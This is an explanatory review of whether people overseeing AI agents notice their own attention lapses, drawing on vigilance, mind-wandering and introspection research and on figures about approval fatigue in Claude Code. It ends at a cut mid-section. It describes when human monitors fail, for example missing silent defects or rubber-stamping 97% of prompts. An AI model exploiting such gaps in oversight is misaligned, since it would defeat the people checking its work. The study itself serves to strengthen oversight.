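# Whether human overseers can know when their own monitoring of AI has lapsed

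## What counts as a lapse in monitoring AI, and what does noticing one require?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The makers of AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks, such as writing software or placing an order, with little direction) commonly ask users to approve risky steps or check the result. An overseer is anyone whose job is to watch, approve or review an AI system's work.

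Oversight of this kind depends on the overseer's attention, which comes and goes. A lapse does little harm if the overseer notices it quickly and looks again. An unnoticed lapse is worse, because the record will still show that a person was on duty or clicked "approve", and everyone who later relies on the work will treat it as checked. Whether people notice their own lapses is an empirical question, and psychologists began studying a closely related one during the Second World War, in people who watched radar screens.

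### Three oversight jobs

One monitoring job is to watch a system live. ChatGPT agent, a product that let OpenAI's chatbot operate websites on a user's behalf, had a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision on certain sites, according to OpenAI's help page. VentureBeat reported at the launch that the mode paused the agent when the user became inactive. Inactivity is a rough measure of inattention, because someone who moved the mouse while thinking about something else would presumably pass as active.

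Another job is to approve single actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes how Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by default asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. The user read the proposed command and allowed or refused it, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Since August 2026, an automated check has made most of these decisions by default on individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

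Other overseers see the work only after it is finished. According to Anthropic, agents at the robotics company Nuro run overnight and leave finished code changes for engineers to review by morning. The hardest errors for a reviewer to catch are silent defects, which trigger no warning and pass the checks provided. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising an agent, found that participants could fail to catch such defects even while they appeared actively engaged.

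The same person often does more than one of these jobs while wanting the task finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user must pursue a goal with the agent and also judge whether each of its steps is safe.

### How monitoring lapses

A monitoring lapse is a period in which an overseer is nominally on duty but isn't paying attention to what the AI does or isn't really evaluating it. This definition covers several different states.

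In the simplest kind of lapse, the overseer is looking at a phone or has left the room. In mind wandering, the overseer's eyes stay on the screen while they think about something unrelated to the task. Drowsiness, a third kind, can end in microsleeps, brief involuntary episodes of sleep during which the person cannot notice anything, including the microsleep itself.

Shallow checking is harder to notice, both for the overseer and for anyone watching. Overseers read the AI's output and think about it, so they could honestly say they were concentrating, but they rely on a shortcut that does not test what matters. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who took a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests. Automation complacency, the tendency to check an automated system less when it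 has usually been right, can also lead to shallow checking.

Overseers who deliberately skip checks, by contrast, know that they are not checking. Claude Code has a setting that turns off every permission prompt, with the word "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. These users have what psychologists call meta-awareness, meaning that they know, at the time, where their attention is.

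The boundary between skipping a check on purpose and drifting into missing it is not sharp. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering* (Martínez-Pérez, Baxos and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes people who let their minds wander on purpose from those whose minds wander unintentionally, and only the first group made a choice they could report. But clicking "approve" can begin as a decision to trust the agent and become a reflex, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure proves little by itself, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users' rejection of 39% of the agent's plans is more telling, although a plan also gives a user more to disagree with than a single command does.

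### Lapses and missing skill or information

Overseers can miss an error even when they are paying close attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), like the earlier *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), treats monitoring as signal detection, a search for cues that something is wrong. In its framework, a cue must be available to the overseer, who must detect it and then interpret it correctly.

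One of their examples is a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. Suppose the tool misses a bleed and a radiologist approves its report. If the radiologist's screen showed the tool's probability score without the scan, the radiologist lacked the information needed to catch the error. If the radiologist studied the scan but had never learned to recognise that kind of bleed, they lacked the skill. Monitoring lapsed only if the radiologist could see the scan and knew what such a bleed looks like, but wasn't paying attention, perhaps because they were thinking about the next patient.

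A rough test for a lapse is whether the same person, with the same screen and the same time, would catch the error on a fresh and careful second look. The test has awkward cases. Mitchell and colleagues stress that agents produce plans, actions and written reasoning faster than anyone can read them. An overseer who falls behind has not lapsed in a useful sense, because no amount of attention would have been enough. An employer may also tell reviewers that passing the tests is sufficient, in which case the fault lies in the design of the job and not with a reviewer who looks no further. These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Training will not help an overseer who has stopped paying attention, and a reminder to concentrate will not help one who is alert but lacks the relevant knowledge.

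### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory version of the job, observers watched a clock hand step round a blank face and reported its rare double jumps. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that detection dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. This tendency to detect fewer rare events as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

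Researchers still disagree about what changes in the observer during the watch. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) defines the terms needed to follow the dispute. A hit is a report of a signal that is present, a miss is a failure to report one, and a false alarm is a report of a signal that is absent. At each moment the observer has some amount of evidence for a signal and reports one when the evidence passes a cutoff. Perceptual sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence when a signal is present and when it is absent, measured in units of the spread around those averages.

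Suppose the evidence averages 0 without a signal and 2 with one, the spread is 1 in both cases, and the cutoff stands at 1. Three different changes would each bring hits down from 84% to about 50%:

| Change during the watch | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None (start of the watch) | 84% | 16% |
| Reluctance: the cutoff rises from 1 to 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Lower perceptual sensitivity: the average with a signal falls from 2 to 1 | 50% | 16% |
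| Lapses: the observer takes in nothing and reports nothing 40% of the time | 50% | 10% |

Growing reluctance to report a signal can be distinguished from lost perceptual sensitivity only by the false alarms, and many vigilance experiments produce hardly any. If false alarms start near zero, they have almost no room to fall, so growing reluctance looks like lost sensitivity.

Klein and Feltmate trace the argument over why detection declines during a watch to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter cutoff for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of perceptual sensitivity. In the same year, Jerison and Pickett emphasised whether the observer was attending to the display at all. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues seemed to support lost sensitivity, which appeared in the large majority of 138 experimental conditions. Thomson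 and colleagues challenged that reading in 2016 with an experiment in which people looked for the names of four-legged creatures in a stream of words. Some of the other words named creatures without four legs, and people mistook these lures for targets often enough to give a measurable false-alarm rate. When the researchers compared responses to targets and lures alone, the shift towards caution remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

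A more recent method varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people report it at each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter cutoff for reporting a signal shifts the curve sideways, and lower perceptual sensitivity flattens its slope. Lapses lower its top, because a person who sometimes misses even the most obvious signals was probably not paying attention at those moments. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used this method in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* and found all three changes in 99 young adults. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) tested 356 people under conditions chosen to provoke a loss of sensitivity, with noisy images and 40 trials a minute. They found decisive evidence of stricter cutoffs and more frequent lapses, and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They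 also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported such a loss and traced it to a misspecified model.

A real loss of sensitivity may still contribute to the vigilance decrement in some tasks. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), measured sensitivity fell over 18 minutes by more than one standard deviation without feedback and by 0.4 with it. But the experiment computed sensitivity (d′) from hits and false alarms, a method that lapses and scarce false alarms can distort. Klein and Feltmate accept that measured losses can be artefacts but think it unwarranted to reject them for every task. Reluctance and lapses are better supported as general causes.

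How large are the lapses? Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, used a task somewhat closer to office work. They asked people to imagine being cybersecurity officers, showed them four numbers every 1.5 seconds, and had them press a key when the numbers as a group suggested malicious activity. The researchers modelled the chance of a "yes" as

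P(yes) = (1 − φ) × Φ((R − κ) / τ) + φ × π

Here φ is the lapse rate, the share of trials on which the person is inattentive and guesses, and π is the chance that such a guess is "yes". The other terms describe attentive trials. R is the average of the numbers shown, κ is the person's cutoff, τ is the error in the person's estimate of the average, and Φ is the function that converts the result into a probability. Among the 180 people analysed, the estimated lapse rate rose from about 5% in the first four minutes of a 12-minute watch to about 7% in the last four. The hit rate fell by only one percentage point, partly because people also became better at estimating the average, so it would not have revealed the rise in lapses on its own.

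The cutoff did not drift in that experiment, perhaps because the instructions gave a clear dividing line at 500. Signals were also common, appearing in one trial in five. In an earlier study of mental arithmetic that Gyles and colleagues cite, signals appeared in 2% of trials or fewer, and the hit rate fell by roughly 35 percentage points from the first six-minute block to the second. That study is closer to the situation of someone overseeing a mostly reliable AI system, where signals are also rare.

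Psychologists also disagree about why the decrement happens. Some hold that sustained attention drains a limited mental resource. Others think the resource stays constant but control over it weakens, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. Still others think people keep weighing a dull task against more rewarding things to think about. The expectancy account is that observers learn how rare signals are and report fewer of them. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) concludes that no single theory accounts for the whole pattern.

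On the expectancy account, overseers can become less likely to object without becoming less attentive, so asking themselves whether they are concentrating won't reveal the change. After watching an agent behave well for three hours, a person may see an odd command, think about it, and let it pass, even though they would have questioned the same command in the first ten minutes. They are still paying attention, but they now want more evidence before objecting. This could explain a decline reported by Anthropic, in which paid testers of Claude Code blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Without a count of the harmless commands the testers also blocked, nobody can say how much of the fall was due to inattention and how much to reluctance to object.

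### The probability of noticing

For true lapses, the important quantity is the probability that the overseer notices a lapse that has occurred, which is easy to confuse with the frequency of lapses. An overseer who lapses on 5% of an agent's actions and never notices leaves 5% of the actions unexamined. Another who lapses on 20% but notices 90% of those lapses in time to go back and examine the actions leaves only 2% unexamined.

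The overseer must notice a lapse in time to act on it. Gaube and colleagues observe that the delay between a cue and a possible failure limits what an overseer can do about the failure. In a made-up example of 100 lapses, the overseer notices 30 at once, 25 late, and 45 never. The probability of noticing is 55%, but if the agent has already sent the payment or deleted the files in all 25 late cases, the probability of noticing in time is only 30%.

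How soon an overseer must notice a lapse depends on the job. Someone watching a live agent may have seconds, and someone approving single actions has until they click to approve. A reviewer of finished code who reaches the end of a file and realises they didn't take in the last two pages can scroll up and reread them. If 15 of the 25 late cases could be fixed this way, the share noticed in time to be useful would rise to 45%.

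Overseers can also suspect a lapse that did not happen. Someone who rereads everything because they suspect they have drifted will notice every lapse but get very little done. Self-monitoring is therefore a signal detection task in which the lapse is the signal, and a high rate of noticing lapses is hard to interpret without also counting the false alarms.

Overseers cannot work out the probability from their own experience, because they can count only the lapses they noticed. The person in the example knows of 55 lapses but not the other 45. Researchers therefore need a count that does not depend on overseers noticing their own lapses. In the laboratory, they usually use thought probes, which means interrupting people at unpredictable moments and asking what they were thinking about just before.

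## How often do people notice that their attention has drifted?

A thought probe can reveal that someone's attention has drifted, but it also ends the lapse, so researchers can't tell whether the person would have noticed it unaided. Researchers therefore often also ask people to press a key whenever they catch themselves mind wandering. Psychologists call a lapse "self-caught" if the person reports it with the key, and "probe-caught" if a probe reveals it first.

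### Catching oneself and being caught

Much of this work uses reading, because most people know the experience of reaching the bottom of a page and realising that they took in none of it. In a 2004 study by Jonathan Schooler and colleagues, readers caught themselves doing this about 5.4 times in 45 minutes, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *How Much Do You ‘Zone Out’ While Reading?*

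In *Lost in the Sauce*, Sayette, Reichle and Schooler (2009) used both methods to study the effects of alcohol. They gave 54 men either vodka with cranberry juice or a convincing placebo, then had them read *War and Peace* on a computer for up to 30 minutes. The researchers first explained that zoning out is when readers realise they have no idea what they just read and were thinking about something else. The men pressed a key whenever they caught themselves doing it. Two to four minutes after each key press or probe, a tone sounded and the men reported whether they had been zoning out at that moment.

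The sober readers answered "yes" to 12% of the probes and caught themselves 1.48 times on average. The drinkers answered "yes" to 25% but caught themselves only 1.24 times. Their minds wandered about twice as often, so they would have caught themselves about three times if they had been as likely to notice as the sober readers. Sayette and colleagues conclude that alcohol makes people wander more and also makes them less likely to notice. The shortfall was statistically significant, but the calculation depends on an exact doubling, which is uncertain because the average sober reader answered "yes" to a probe less than once.

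A probe can also catch a lapse that the person has noticed. Sayette and colleagues do not report how many of the men already knew they were zoning out when the tone sounded. Some may have known but not yet pressed the key, and others may have been seconds away from noticing.

### Schooler's account of meta-awareness

Schooler explains such results by distinguishing between having a thought and knowing that one is having it, an account summarised in *A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia* (Garg, Watt and colleagues, 2025). A reader who starts planning a beach holiday is fully conscious of those plans, but may not know that they have stopped following the book. To know this, they have to check what they are thinking about, which people do only now and then. Between checks, the daydream can continue while their eyes move down the page.

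Attention to the task and meta-awareness can therefore occur separately. Garg and colleagues call it "tuning out" when people knowingly let their minds wander and "zoning out" when they do so unknowingly. Someone absorbed in the task may also not be noticing where their attention is, which does no harm.

If Schooler is right, a firm intention to watch one's own attention offers limited protection, because a lapse can begin just after one check and last until the next. An outside event may prompt the check. Garg and colleagues give the example of a driver lost in thought at a traffic light who realises it only when another car honks. An overseer gets no such prompt when an AI's work contains a silent defect.

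Mind-wandering also seems to do more harm when people don't notice it. Sayette and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people made more errors when they were unaware that their minds had wandered, and in which readers' comprehension suffered more from episodes caught by a probe than from episodes the readers caught themselves.

### How often people say they knew

Many studies of awareness use the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) or a similar task. Digits appear one at a time, and people press a key for every digit except one, usually 3. Pressing is nearly always correct, so it soon becomes a habit, and someone who presses for a 3 was probably not paying attention. Researchers also look for uneven response times, missed presses, and presses too early to be a reaction to the digit. The SART reverses Mackworth's clock task, in which observers responded only to a rare signal.

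Drescher, Van den Bussche and Desender (2018), in *Absence without leave or leave without absence*, gave 63 young people a SART that showed a new digit every two and a half seconds and included 12 probes. At each probe, people said whether they had just been fully focused, had an empty mind, been thinking about something else and only just noticed, or been thinking about something else and known it. They reported wandering with awareness at 23.8% of probes, wandering without awareness at 9.9%, and an empty mind at 15.1%. If empty minds are not counted as wandering, people said they had known about roughly 71% of their wandering.

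Qin, Perdoni and He (2011), in *Dissociation of Subjectively Reported and Behaviorally Indexed Mind Wandering*, got nearly the opposite result while recording the brain activity of 14 students. The students watched digits that changed three times a second and responded only to a 3, which appeared in 1.2% of trials. At each probe they rated how far they had been on or off the task, and then how aware they had been of where their attention was. They rated themselves off task at about a third of the probes, and unaware at 66% of those.

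Du, Tolmie and Gordon (2026), in *Mind-wandering in China and the UK*, relied mainly on interviews. They asked 49 people to write out the numbers from 1 to 400, a deliberately dull task, and then talked with them about similar experiences in daily life. In 76% of the 198 statements about awareness that the researchers coded, people said they had known their minds were wandering.

| Study | Task | How people reported awareness | Wandering with awareness |
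|---|---|---|---|
| Drescher and colleagues | Press for every digit except 3 | Chose one of four descriptions | 71% (49% if empty minds count as unaware) |
| Qin and colleagues | Press only for a rare 3 | Rated awareness on a seven-point scale | 34% |
| Du and colleagues | Write numbers, then an interview | Described daily experiences | 76% (57% without wandering that people let continue) |

### Why the estimates disagree

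The two studies offered different answer choices, which explains part of the gap. Qin and colleagues had no "empty mind" option, so a student whose mind had gone blank would probably have chosen "off task" and "unaware". If Drescher and colleagues' "empty mind" answers also count as unaware, their awareness figure falls from 71% to 49%, which closes more than half the gap.

The word "unaware" may also have meant different things. On 22% of the occasions when they were on task, Qin and colleagues' students rated themselves unaware of where their attention was. They were presumably absorbed in the digits and not thinking about their own attention, which Schooler's account allows. The rating therefore measures whether people had been thinking about their attention, which is broader than whether they had missed a lapse.

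Even a yes-or-no question can produce inaccurate answers. In *Mind-blanking*, Ward and Wegner (2013) had 23 people read *War and Peace* and probed them about one mental state at a time: wandering, blank or focused. Readers answered "yes" to 49% of the probes about wandering, 14% of those about blankness and 59% of those about focus. A reader should be in only one of these states at a time, so the figures should add up to about 100%, but they add up to over 120%. Some people probably agreed with whatever the probe suggested. Polychroni and colleagues have shown that false feedback about performance can also change people's answers.

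The tasks also differed. Drescher and colleagues' probe session lasted about ten minutes and required frequent responses, whereas Qin and colleagues' students practised for 42 minutes, then did eight sessions of about ten minutes each, and rarely had to respond. The standard SART also gives people accidental feedback, because someone who presses for a 3 often realises the mistake at once. Drescher and colleagues suspect that such errors reminded people that their minds had been wandering. Students who missed a rare 3 in Qin and colleagues' task got no such feedback. Someone watching a mostly reliable AI agent is in a position closer to theirs, so the lower figure for awareness may be the better guide for that job.

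It is also the less certain figure. With 14 students who varied widely, the difference between aware and unaware reports was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086).

Deliberate wandering raises estimates of how often people notice, because a person who decides to think about dinner during a boring task will say that they knew. In Du and colleagues' interviews, 87 of the 150 statements about aware wandering described people letting it continue. Without those statements, awareness drops from 76% to 57%. Even 57% is probably too high, because people talking about their daily lives can recall only the wandering that they noticed at some point.

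In more than half of the cases where people in these interviews said they had known their minds were wandering, they did not return to the task. Most tasks in daily life matter less than approving a payment, but a bored overseer may well also notice their mind wandering and let it continue.

A probe records only whether a person knew at that moment that their attention had drifted. Someone who was unaware then might have noticed ten seconds later, so none of these percentages is the probability of noticing a lapse.

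### Why the ratio of self-caught to probe-caught lapses is not a detection rate

Comparing the numbers of self-caught and probe-caught lapses seems to get around this problem. Ward and Wegner list ratios of 1.53, 1.70 and 1.95 from earlier studies of mind wandering during reading. The highest comes from Sayette and colleagues' sober readers, who had 1.48 self-caught episodes for every 0.76 probe-caught ones. The lowest comes from *Out for a smoke*, in which Sayette, Schooler and Reichle gave a similar task to 44 smokers, some of them deprived of nicotine.

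People can press the key at any time, but a probe finds a lapse only if it happens to arrive during one. Most of the lapses that people miss fall between probes, so the ratio leaves them out. With a ratio of 2, people therefore catch fewer than two lapses for every one they miss, which is a detection rate below 67%.

Suppose a reader's mind wanders N times in a session of length T, each episode lasts L on average, and the reader notices a share s of them. The reader then presses the key sN times. The reader spends a fraction NL/T of the session wandering, so k probes at random moments should find about kNL/T episodes. Dividing one by the other gives

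self-caught ÷ probe-caught = sT / (kL)

The ratio depends on the number of probes and the length of the episodes, but not on the number of episodes. Doubling the number of probes would roughly halve the ratio even if people noticed just as many lapses.

Sayette and colleagues' numbers show how little the ratio reveals about noticing. Their sober readers read for about 24 minutes, and 0.76 of 6.8 probes found them wandering, which implies about 160 seconds of wandering in total. The share that they noticed depends on how many episodes made up those 160 seconds:

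| Average length of an episode | Implied number of episodes | Share that readers caught themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 10.7 | 14% |
| 30 seconds | 5.4 | 28% |
| 60 seconds | 2.7 | 55% |
| 90 seconds | 1.8 | 83% |

This calculation is rough because the probes were not perfectly random and the averages come from few events. But every row is consistent with the same ratio of 1.95. The study did not measure how long the episodes lasted.

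The ratio is more useful for comparing two groups who get the same number of probes, as Sayette and colleagues did. In their study, it fell to 0.82 among the drinkers. But alcohol may have lowered the ratio by making each episode longer, so that the drinkers noticed a similar share of episodes but noticed them later. For someone watching a live AI agent, noticing later could be just as bad as noticing less often.

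### When the mind goes blank

The same problem affects the most striking ratio in this literature, which concerns mind blanking, a state in which people say they were thinking about nothing. Ward and Wegner asked 143 people to read at home for 30 minutes, press a key when they noticed that their mind had gone blank, and answer probes. On average, people noticed blankness themselves 5.01 times and reported it in response to probes 1.23 times, a ratio of about 4 to 1. The ratio could be higher than for mind wandering because people notice blankness more readily, or because blank episodes are shorter, as Ward and Wegner acknowledge they may be. If blank episodes lasted half as long as wandering ones, that alone would turn a ratio of 2 into a ratio of 4.

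Mind blanking seems to do less harm when people can set their own pace. In another of Ward and Wegner's experiments, 75 people read a passage from *Anna Karenina*, either at their own pace or as it scrolled up the screen. Among those who set their own pace, people who reported more blanking understood the text as well as the others. When the text scrolled, people who blanked more did worse on the comprehension test. Ward and Wegner suggest that people stop reading when their mind goes blank and then resume where they left off, which scrolling text doesn't allow. People who reported more mind wandering did worse in both conditions, presumably because they kept moving their eyes over the text without taking it in. By this reasoning, a reviewer of finished code may lose only a little time when their mind goes blank, while someone watching an agent's actions stream past would miss whatever the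 agent did in the meantime.

### Changes over the course of a task

*Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people whose performance declines also show an increase in mind wandering. In the study, 310 students did a ten-minute online SART with 15 probes, which was divided into three blocks for analysis. Accuracy, scored using both kinds of error, fell by 7% from the first block to the last. The students' ratings of how far off task they were rose by 26%, though only from about 1.4 to 1.8 on a five-point scale. Students whose accuracy fell faster also tended to report a faster rise in wandering (the two rates of change correlated at −0.48). Response times also became more uneven as wandering increased.

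A correlation of that size leaves most of the differences in decline unexplained, and it cannot establish that wandering caused the errors. Students who noticed their mistakes might have concluded that their minds had been wandering. Still, their answers gave some indication of how well they were doing. Wandering increased less among students who said they were motivated and interested, so overseers' minds may wander less during important work than during routine approvals.

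Schwartzman and colleagues did not ask whether the students had known that their minds were wandering. Ward and Wegner's experiments on mind blanking hint that noticing gets worse with time. As people read on, they caught themselves going blank less often, while probes caught them blank more often. In an experiment with two six-minute reading periods, the number of self-caught blanks fell during each period, but the totals for the two periods were similar, so the decline did not simply continue from the first period into the second.

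Ward and Wegner conclude that people become less aware of going blank the longer they read. Readers might instead have become less willing to press the key, just as observers on a long watch become more reluctant to report a signal. Either change would be a problem for an employer who relied on overseers to report their own lapses, because overseers would report less often as they lapsed more often.

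### Are some people better at noticing?

People differ in how they answer. In Qin and colleagues' study, the share of off-task moments in which students said they were unaware of drifting had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Drescher and colleagues' participants did a version of the SART in which they pressed a key when they caught their attention wandering. They did so 7.3 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. But the count alone can't show whether someone who presses the key often is good at noticing or just wanders a lot.

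Drescher and colleagues looked for a more general skill behind these differences. People with better metacognition, meaning they are better judges of their own thinking, might also be better at recognising when their minds have wandered. To measure metacognition, the researchers showed people two circles filled with dots, asked which held more, and had them rate their confidence in each choice. People scored well if they were more confident when right than when wrong, after the researchers adjusted for how well each person could see the difference.

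Drescher and colleagues then scored how well each person's reports of wandering matched their behaviour on the SART. The score was high if the person's responses were clearly worse in the four trials before they reported being off task than when they were supposedly on task. In the version with probes, people with good metacognition scored slightly lower (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), although the researchers had expected them to score well. In the version with the key, there was no reliable relationship between metacognition and the score. People with good metacognition did not show fewer behavioural signs of wandering either.

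The small negative result may not mean much. Drescher and colleagues had no clear explanation for it, but suggested that people with good metacognition may have let their minds wander deliberately without reporting it. Their score is also an imperfect measure of noticing. In the version with probes, the computer prompted everyone, so nobody had to notice unaided. In the version with the key, the researchers treated all trials except the four before each key press as on task, which counts any unnoticed wandering as attention.

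The study is therefore weak evidence that good metacognition makes people worse at noticing that their minds have wandered, and no evidence that it makes them better. An employer who chose overseers for their ability to tell when their answers were right would have no good reason to expect them to notice sooner when their attention had drifted.

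## How do people judge whether they were paying attention?

Drescher and colleagues suspected that mistakes in the SART remind people that their minds have been wandering. If so, a person who says "my mind was wandering" may have inferred this from a mistake without having observed the wandering itself.

### Observation or inference

On one account, people observe their attention directly. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson accepted in 1977 that people know what they are attending to, although they argued that people often invent reasons for their own behaviour. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* (Kane, Smeekens and colleagues, 2021) uses this distinction to defend thought probes. A probe asks what a person was thinking about, not why, so the answer should involve less guesswork.

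On the rival account, people infer where their attention was from whatever evidence they have, including how well they seem to be doing. If they believe mind-wandering makes mistakes more likely, they will treat a mistake as evidence that their mind wandered.

The accounts make different predictions about an attentive person who sees a false sign that they made a mistake. If people observe their attention directly, the false sign should not change what they report. If they infer it, some will conclude that their minds had wandered.

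### False signs of a mistake

*Introspective Access or Retrospective Inference?* (Polychroni, Konishi and colleagues, 2025) tested these predictions in two experiments. In one, 40 adults pressed a key in time with a square that flashed every 1.3 seconds. After every fifth flash, they saw a green or red circle that supposedly showed how well they had kept time, but the computer chose the colours at random, half green and half red. After 72 of the circles, participants reported whether they had just been mind wandering and how confident they were in that answer.

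People reported wandering more often after a red circle than after a green one. They also reported it more often when their timing had been uneven, which is a common sign of inattention, but the effect of the red circle remained when the researchers controlled for timing. They estimated that a red circle raised the odds of reporting wandering by about 46%. Someone who reports wandering on 45% of the probes after a green circle would therefore report it on about 54% after a red one. People who said they had been on task were also six points less sure of it, on a 100-point scale, after a red circle.

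Most participants took the circles seriously. When asked directly, 24 of the 40 said they had noticed something unusual about the feedback, but only two thought it was random.

Because the red circle might have disrupted people's attention or hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, Polychroni and colleagues ran another experiment, online, with a subtler sign. On some trials the computer waited for the key press, then showed the square 350 milliseconds late, which made a well-timed press seem premature. Half of the 64 probes followed a late square and half followed one shown on time.

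The 111 people in the analysis reported wandering more often after a late square. The effect was about half as large as the red circle's, or roughly five percentage points for someone who reports wandering a little under half the time. Their confidence that they had been on task fell again, but only by 1.3 points out of 100.

Some participants noticed the delay. Only 18% mentioned unprompted that the rhythm had varied, but 82% said so when asked directly. This probably weakened the effect, because anyone who realised the square was late had no reason to blame their own attention.

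The false signs had little effect on whether people said they had been aware that their minds were wandering. People reported awareness in 62% of wandering episodes in the first experiment and 66% in the second. Late squares slightly increased reports of unaware wandering, but not reliably in a smaller sample, and the coloured circles had no reliable effect. Polychroni and colleagues suggest that people have no firm beliefs about how awareness relates to performance, so they can't infer from a mistake whether they were aware.

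### A forced mistake

People can also blame mind wandering for a real mistake that has another cause. *Mind-Wandering or Task-Unrelated Thought Reports May Be a Response to Performance* (2025) describes a version of the SART in which the digits ran repeatedly in order from 0 to 9, so students soon knew which digit would come next. At the end, one group saw the 0 they expected, while another saw a 3 instead. About 80% of the second group pressed the key by mistake.

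Everyone then rated their thoughts during the last digit, from 0 (entirely about the task) to 100 (entirely about something else). The average rating was 40 in the group that saw the expected digit and 49 in the group that saw the surprise 3, even though the task had been the same for both groups until then. The difference was statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 17.5 points.

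The surprise may also have changed what the students were thinking. The question was about the last digit, the only moment when the two groups' experiences differed. Some students who had just made a mistake may have thought "oh no" and counted that as a thought about something other than the task.

The researchers nevertheless doubt that mind wandering causes many SART errors. Among students who saw the surprise 3, those who wrongly pressed the key had responded to the previous digit in 263 milliseconds on average, compared with 421 for those who held back. About 73% of each group could name the last digit afterwards, so those who made the mistake do not seem to have been less aware of the screen. They may have been pressing fast because they thought they knew what came next.

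Head and Helton had earlier tried to show the same thing, but Kane and colleagues call their attempt unfair because participants had to answer unexpected memory questions before they reported their thoughts. The forced-error experiment asked about thoughts first. Kane and colleagues accept that mistakes can influence reports, and cite a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people reported more mind wandering when probed after a 3 than after another digit.

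### Evidence that people observe their attention

People could be using both signs of a mistake and something more direct. Polychroni and colleagues point out that reports of mind wandering also correlate with particular patterns of brain activity, eye movement and pupil size, which people are unlikely to have used as clues. The researchers who forced errors are less sure, noting that brain signals can correlate with things people can feel, such as blinking or a muscle tremor.

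Better evidence comes from situations where people knew of no mistake to go by. According to Kane and colleagues, people who report more mind wandering also understand texts and lectures less well, even though reading and listening don't show them how well they are doing. People also report more mind wandering after errors they didn't notice.

*Neural Correlates of the Time Course of the Waxing and Waning* (Sajda, 2012) describes an experiment by Macdonald and colleagues in which people looked for targets in briefly presented images, then rated how confident they were in each decision and how focused they had been. Both ratings correlated with performance, but not significantly with each other. If people had judged their focus by how well they thought they had done, the two ratings should have been correlated.

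People's confidence in a report of mind wandering may also be some guide to whether the report is accurate. Polychroni, Herrojo Ruiz and Terhune (2022), in *Introspection confidence predicts EEG decoding of self-generated thoughts and meta-awareness*, recorded the brain activity of 46 people as they listened to an audiobook. People's confidence in their reports predicted how well a computer could identify the reported state from the recordings. Listening to an audiobook produces no visible mistakes, so people probably based their confidence on something other than noticing errors.

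### When people cannot remember their thoughts

The two accounts may each be right about different moments. In *How Do You Know If You Were Mind Wandering?*, Mathews, Bin Faiz and Brosowsky (2024) distinguish remembering an off-task thought from merely feeling that one was inattentive. Their probes offered three answers: on task, off task with a memory of the thought, and off task without one. The last answer covers more than mind blanking, because a person may have had a thought and forgotten it.

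In the first experiment, 139 students did either the usual SART or an easier version with the digits in order. In the second, 193 students tapped along to a metronome.

| Task | On task | Off task, thought remembered | Off task, thought not remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SART, random order | 57% | 24% | 18% |
| SART, digits in order | 46% | 35% | 19% |
| Metronome | 44% | 40% | 16% |

Students who more often reported feeling inattentive without remembering an off-task thought did worse on the SART (a correlation of −0.35) and tapped more unevenly (0.31). Those who more often remembered an off-task thought did not perform reliably worse on either task.

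Mathews and colleagues think the two kinds of report have different causes. A person with attention to spare can think about dinner and still do an easy task well, and will remember the thought. The feeling of having drifted off without a remembered thought may reflect a failure to control attention, which harms performance. Polychroni and colleagues suggest instead that people who remember no thought rely more on how well they seem to be doing, in which case poor performance would produce the feeling.

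Correlations across students cannot show which of these explanations is right. Both experiments also took place online, so the researchers could not see whether people were taking breaks. But if Polychroni and colleagues are right, signs of a mistake should matter most for off-task reports without a remembered thought, which made up 29% to 43% of all off-task reports in these tasks.

### Combining inner evidence with outside signs

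Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tested directly whether people rely more on outside signs when their inner evidence is weak. They showed 30 people a face and a spiral, one on top of the other, and let them choose which to attend to. A computer guessed the choice from their brain activity. The screen then showed the item they had supposedly chosen, using the computer's guess on 75% of trials and the other item on 25%. The researchers had warned participants that this feedback could be deceptive.

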